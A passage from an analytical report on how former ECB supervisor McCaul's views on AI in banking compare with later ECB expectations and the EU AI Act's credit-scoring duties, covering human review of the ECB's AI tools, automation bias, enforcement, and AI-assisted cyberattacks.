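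This is a smaller retreat from what McCaul announced than it may seem. The guide would not have bound banks either, and she had said the same of the ECB's cloud guide. The law still requires a board to have adequate collective knowledge, and supervisors can still impose binding measures on a particular bank. But banks lose some of the advance notice she wanted. A board about to approve a credit tool knows that it must be competent to understand the risks, but it will have to judge whether it is from examples, without a statement of the ECB's expectations.

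### People and the ECB's own AI

In September 2024 McCaul said that supervisors using AI tools would continue to review and approve the work and take the final decisions. A year earlier, in *Technology, data and innovation* (McCaul, 2023), she had wanted them to stay "in the driver's seat". The ECB has kept to that position since she left, judging by iason's summary of a speech by Machado. She applied this rule to supervisors and did not say that a person must approve every decision a bank makes with AI.

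One of the tools, Heimdall, processes the papers that banks submit about prospective board members, so software already has a small part in the ECB's checks on who is fit to oversee a bank. Medusa helps draft and check reports on banks' internal models, and GABI generates and refines statistical models on a large scale.

Human review can easily become a formality. Psychologists use the term automation bias for people's tendency to accept a computer's suggestion and stop looking for evidence against it. Suppose a tool drafts 100 findings a month and five contain a serious error. A supervisor who compares every draft with the evidence might catch four of the five. If she starts to skim after several months of mostly good drafts, she might catch only one. Four wrong findings a month would then go out with her signature, although the official procedure has not changed.

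The pressure to save time makes this worse. If a finding takes three hours to write and one hour to check properly, the tool saves 200 hours a month on 100 findings. If the check takes ten minutes, it saves about 283 hours. A manager who looks only at hours saved will prefer the supervisor who checks for ten minutes.

Some reviewers also lack the skill to check the work. In *Revue Banque* McCaul welcomed the prospect of supervisors with no programming experience querying Agora, the ECB's shared store of supervisory data, in plain language while AI writes the database code. In September 2024 she compared this to her son, a programmer, reviewing code that AI has written for him. But her son can read the code, while a supervisor who can't may ask for all loans more than 90 days overdue, get a total that omits one category, and have no way of noticing because the number looks reasonable.

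The rule still has some use because a supervisor who decides can at least answer for the decision. How much protection it gives depends on the tool and on how the ECB organises the checking. In one use McCaul described, AI answers questions about supervisory methods and cites internal documents that a reader can look up. For drafts and database queries, the ECB could insert a few known errors and count how many its staff catch. It could also have a programmer check a sample of the queries.

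McCaul thinks supervisors learn AI's risks by using it. The ECB similarly considered it sound practice for bank staff to try out chatbots and other AI tools, partly to learn the risks at first hand. ecbwatch also sees the ECB's tools as a chance to build IT skills, but notes that banks privately complain about mistakes and glitchy interfaces. Of these tools, GABI is probably the best for learning about credit models, because its users have to compare statistical models and decide which to trust.

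Experience reviewing AI's work may carry over better than knowledge of any particular tool. If a bank says its loan officers check every decision, a supervisor who has approved a fluent but wrong AI draft knows to ask how many decisions they overturned last month and how long they spent on each.

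## How her views compare with ECB expectations and the EU AI Act

McCaul wanted a law on AI but said very little about what it should contain. In Turin in July 2022, she "strongly" welcomed the EU's plan for harmonised rules and said an established framework was a prerequisite for the mature use of AI. A footnote cites the ECB's *Opinion of the European Central Bank of 29 December 2021* (2021), which comments on the European Commission's draft of the AI Act. In February 2024, when the law was almost finished, she mentioned it once in *Revue Banque*, as a subject for staff training. She doesn't go through the Act's duties in either text, so any closer match between her concerns and the law is an inference.

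The ECB's Governing Council adopted the opinion, not the Supervisory Board on which McCaul sat. She cited it without comment, so it is evidence of the institution's position but only weak evidence of her own.

### What the ECB wanted from the law

The draft AI Act classed nearly all AI credit scoring of individuals as high-risk, which meant extra duties for providers and users. It also defined AI broadly enough to include scorecards built with logistic regression, a long-established method that converts a weighted sum of facts about an applicant into a probability of default. The ECB proposed exempting systems that used only linear or logistic regression or decision trees, provided people supervised them and their effect on the assessment was minor. It also wanted to delay the credit-scoring duties until the Commission had adopted common specifications, so that banks would know what counted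 as compliance.

The ECB was just as concerned about its own role. Under the draft, supervisors would have checked, as part of the SREP, whether a bank's scoring system met the Act's requirements. The ECB replied that much of this check concerned people's rights, while its own mandate covers banks' safety and soundness. It asked legislators to state unambiguously that it was not a "market surveillance authority", the EU term for a body that checks whether products comply with the law and can order them off the market. It also noted that withdrawing a model from the market might not stop a bank from using it if the bank had built it for its own use and never sold it.

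In the *Opinion of the European Central Bank of 13 March 2026*, the ECB returned to credit scoring, asking to exempt linear and logistic models but no longer mentioning decision trees. It argued that a small, stable set of parameters fully explains how such a model works, so the model is not a black box and extra duties would add costs without much reducing the risks.

That argument fits McCaul's objection to black boxes better than her concern about bias. A logistic regression that takes points off for certain postcodes is easy to explain and can still disadvantage an ethnic group. The ECB responds that these models already face extensive supervisory scrutiny. But it accepts in the same opinion that banking supervisors generally will not or cannot pursue breaches of the AI Act, so relying on them to find discrimination would be unwise.

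### What the Act requires of a bank

The Act entered into force in August 2024 with credit scoring still on Annex III, its list of high-risk uses. Glacis' *Annex III Classification* reproduces the entry, which covers AI intended to evaluate "the creditworthiness of natural persons" or establish their credit score, except for AI that detects financial fraud. A score can decide whether a person gets a mortgage. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives the example of a credit agency passing on a score, which can then affect access to housing, healthcare or a phone contract. According to the Act's preamble, credit-scoring systems can also perpetuate historical patterns of discrimination.

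Much of a bank's other AI falls outside the entry. The entry covers only "natural persons", not companies, so a model that scores only business borrowers is excluded. The Commission also excludes AI that values a house offered as collateral, monitors existing loans for early signs of default, or sorts customers for marketing, as long as it is not used in judging creditworthiness. A chatbot that helps applicants fill in the form is also excluded, even if it tells them how an answer might affect their chances.

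Legislators probably made the fraud exception because fraud checks protect customers as well as banks, and they did not want to slow those checks down. A wrong alert can still do serious harm, since it may lead a bank to freeze an honest customer's account. In 2021 the ECB pointed out that banks might use AI to monitor payments and profile customers to detect money laundering, but that credit scoring was the only bank-specific use the draft designated as high-risk. The final list does not add anti-money-laundering checks by banks. The subject of McCaul's fullest speech on AI is therefore mostly outside the high-risk duties, and her worry about unexplained alerts has to be addressed under other rules.

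The Act divides duties between providers, who develop a system or put their name on it, and deployers, who use it. A bank that builds its own scoring model is both. If a bank buys the credit tool from the earlier example, the supplier is normally the provider and the bank is the deployer.

Providers have most of the technical work, according to *Targeted stakeholder consultation on classification of AI systems as high risk*, a summary by the banking trade association AFME. They must control the quality of their data, document the system, keep records, and make sure the system is accurate, robust, secure and designed so that people can oversee it. Before launch, the provider carries out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets these requirements. For credit scoring, it does this without an outside examiner.

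The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of a deployer, in this case the bank. The bank must follow the supplier's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This oversight requirement seems to rule out the arrangement some workshop banks described, in which the human in the loop only explains a decision afterwards. The bank must also ensure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative. It must keep the system's logs for at least six months, suspend the system if it appears to present a risk, and tell applicants that it is using AI in decisions about them. Under other articles, the bank must assess the effects on fundamental rights before using the system, and a refused applicant has the right to an explanation of the AI's role in the decision.

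Some of these requirements overlap with banking law, and the Act avoids duplicating them. A bank that follows the banking rules on internal governance automatically meets the duty to monitor the system, and it can keep the logs with its other regulatory records. For providers, the same rules cover most of the required quality management system. These rules do not replace the requirements for human oversight, suitable input data or notice to applicants.

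The Act also helps with a problem from the American lending studies, where a lender could not ask borrowers about race. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, lets providers and deployers use sensitive data such as ethnic origin to detect and correct bias. They may do so only where other data, including synthetic data, would not work, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards. This makes it legally possible to backtest a model group by group, but a bank that has never collected the data still cannot do so.

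### The timetable and the enforcers

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay because neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the date for credit scoring to 2 December 2027. The ECB had requested a similar delay in 2021, but without a fixed date. Because the regulation sets one, the duties will apply even if the standards are late again.

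Systems already in service when the high-risk rules take effect will be subject to them only if their design later changes significantly. A bank could launch a scoring model in November 2027, before the rules apply, and avoid the new duties as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. This gives it a reason to keep the model even when backtesting shows that it needs a new one. The regulation does not specify whether routine retraining on fresh data counts as a significant change, a question that will matter a great deal to lenders.

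An AI literacy duty has applied since February 2025, but the same regulation weakened it. Banks must take measures to support the AI knowledge of staff who operate or use AI, but they need not guarantee any particular level. McCaul asked for more when she called a board's collective knowledge non-negotiable. The literacy duty may not cover a director who approves a credit tool but never uses it.

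National authorities, rather than the ECB, enforce the Act on banks. Under the European Commission's *Article 74*, this is normally the national financial supervisor, though a country may choose another body. Supervisors can fit these checks into their existing procedures, according to the recital in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, and should tell the ECB without delay about anything relevant to its work. Their enforcement powers start on 2 August 2026, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026), but they cannot enforce the high-risk duties until those duties apply.

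Authorities enforcing the EU AI Act can get full access to a provider's documentation and training data. They can also demand the source code if they need it to judge compliance and other tests have proved insufficient. This partly addresses the problem of suppliers that refuse to disclose their models to banks on trade secret grounds, since they can't refuse the authorities.

### One model, two supervisors

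The ECB's 2021 opinion distinguishes market surveillance, which protects the people an AI system could harm, from banking supervision, which protects the bank and the financial system. The two can lead to different concerns about the same model. In the case of the fintech platform that overestimated women's risk, a supervisor looking only at soundness might see just a profitable group of customers, while an authority protecting people's rights would ask why women were paying too much. Conversely, a model that underestimates everyone's risk equally could ruin a bank without discriminating against anybody.

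In her Turin speech, McCaul said that AI, used wrongly, can undermine rights such as non-discrimination and privacy. She also worried about operational and reputational risks to banks. Because it addresses rights, the speech is closer to the AI Act than the ECB's mandate is.

The two purposes can also conflict over a single model. Large banks may use internal models to calculate how much capital they need, and the Act does not treat these as high-risk. But EU capital rules also require banks to give these models an essential role in approving credit, which ties them closely to credit scoring. If adding an applicant's district improved a bank's default estimates, the banking supervisor might welcome the change, while the market surveillance authority might object that the district is a proxy for ethnic origin. The two authorities would probably also examine the model at different times.

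In March 2026 the ECB asked for a clear legal basis to share what it learns with market surveillance authorities, because the Act mainly provides for information to flow from them to the ECB. It admitted that even good communication would not remove the cause of the conflict. The July regulation left Article 74, which contains the information-sharing rules, and the credit-scoring entry unchanged, so the ECB got neither the change to those rules nor an express exemption for simple models.

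### What the ECB has asked of banks since 2025

In July 2025 the ECB revised its guide to internal models and added expectations for machine learning. A bank that uses machine learning to calculate its capital should be able to explain the model adequately, and the model's performance should justify its complexity. The stricter expectations do not apply to linear models, according to a footnote in the 2026 opinion.

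McCaul had said only that nobody wanted a black box. Under the guide, a bank can weigh a model's complexity against its benefits, at least for capital models, and a similar comparison makes sense for lending. Suppose a bank makes 10,000 loans of €10,000 a year and loses 60% of the amount on each default. If a complex model avoids 15 more defaults than a readable scorecard, it saves €90,000, which may not pay for the extra validation and explanation software. A bank making 100,000 such loans would save €900,000 and have a better case for the complex model. But that saving does nothing for an applicant who wants to know why the bank refused her, so the calculation cannot be the only test.

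Machado covered more topics in his February 2026 speech. The table compares the concerns McCaul had raised with his points and the closest duties in the Act.

| McCaul's concern | Machado, February 2026 | AI Act, for credit scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity | Decision-makers, risk managers, auditors and senior managers need explanations they can use | Clear information for users; an explanation for refused applicants |
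| Model risk | Continuous monitoring and a procedure for unexpected behaviour | Accuracy, robustness and monitoring |
| Bias | A prudential issue if the bank misprices risk | Detection and correction by the provider |
| Data quality | Representative data with a traceable origin | Relevant and representative data |
| Accountability | Clear responsibility for AI-driven decisions | Oversight by competent people with authority |
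| Outside suppliers | Less lock-in and tested alternatives | Written agreements between providers and their suppliers |

Of the topics in the table, accountability is where the ECB's expectations have changed most since McCaul's time. She only listed it among the emerging risks. Machado said supervisors keep finding that IT, data scientists, business lines and control functions each own part of an AI system, but nobody is responsible for the whole. With the credit tool, the data team might blame the lending department for using it on the self-employed, while the lending department might blame the data team for not warning it. Machado said AI does not dilute responsibility: "If anything, it raises the bar." He wants banks to include AI risks in their risk appetite, the statement of how much risk they will accept, and to have risk management and compliance assess important uses before launch.

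Although its title calls technology neutral, Machado's speech is closer to McCaul's earlier view that it is not. He warned that historical data may embed structural biases, particularly in retail credit and customer segmentation, and a model trained on such data would hardly be neutral.

### Generative AI and cyberattacks

Machado treated generative AI as a new kind of dependency. Banks often get it from a few large providers, run it in the cloud, and build on general-purpose models whose workings they cannot fully see. McCaul had warned about lock-in to cloud suppliers and, briefly, about outsourced AI, but she had not combined the two warnings. A bank can test a purchased credit tool's scores against its own past loans, but it has no equally simple test for a general-purpose model that drafts contracts, answers customers and writes code. The ECB's priorities for 2026 to 2028 therefore include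 a more focused look at generative AI applications.

The threat of AI-assisted cyberattacks has become more urgent still. In November 2024 McCaul treated state-backed cyberattacks and generative AI as separate risks, but by May 2026 the two had combined. Elderson urged euro area banks to prepare for attacks using Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, or similar tools, according to Aaj News' *ECB urges banks to brace quickly for AI-assisted cyberattacks* (2026). Large American banks with early access were already using Mythos to find weaknesses in their own systems, while euro area banks had no access. Elderson said this lack of access was no excuse for inaction and made it "even more critical" to act.

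His colleague on the Supervisory Board, Sharon Donnery (2026), in *Interview with Central Banking*, described "a real change of pace" in AI over the preceding months. She recommended that banks keep control of their systems, manage changes carefully, fix vulnerabilities and be able to recover when something fails. McCaul had asked for much the same in her speech on cloud services. The advice is sensible, but a bank that takes three months to fix a flaw will be less safe if attackers can find and exploit it in a day.

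### Whether the guidance was too general

ecbwatch complained that for a long time the ECB had made only "very high-level comments" about AI, followed by guidance on the narrow topic of internal models. The criticism applies to McCaul too. She told banks to pay attention to programming, governance and backtesting, but did not say how often to backtest or what would count as an adequate explanation. The ECB had itself seen the need for more. Its 2021 opinion said that further guidance was necessary to clarify what supervisors expected of banks' internal governance under the Act, because AI was new and complex.

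There is a good argument for applying existing rules to any technology. A bank that misjudges borrowers loses the same amount whether it used a neural network or a spreadsheet. A special rule for AI also invites disputes about what counts as AI, such as the long argument over logistic regression. Detailed rules become outdated quickly, too. If the ECB had written some at the time of the Turin speech, they would probably not have covered generative AI. Linklaters' *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services* reports that the European Banking Authority has compared the Act with existing financial law and told the Commission that this law already addresses key requirements.

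A general duty to manage risk works better for governance than for explainability. Boards already know that somebody must be responsible for a lending decision, and AI does not change that. But the workshop banks could not agree on what "explainable" means, and a general duty does not define the term. Machado also conceded that AI brings qualitative changes that banks cannot address simply by expanding existing frameworks. For those changes, a few worked examples of acceptable and unacceptable explanations would help banks more than another statement of principle.

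ecbwatch does not want the ECB to go too far the other way, since a credit-scoring system and a customer-service chatbot need different controls. It reports that ECB officials privately expect supervisors to require every bank to have a written AI policy, and that they see this as only a matter of time.
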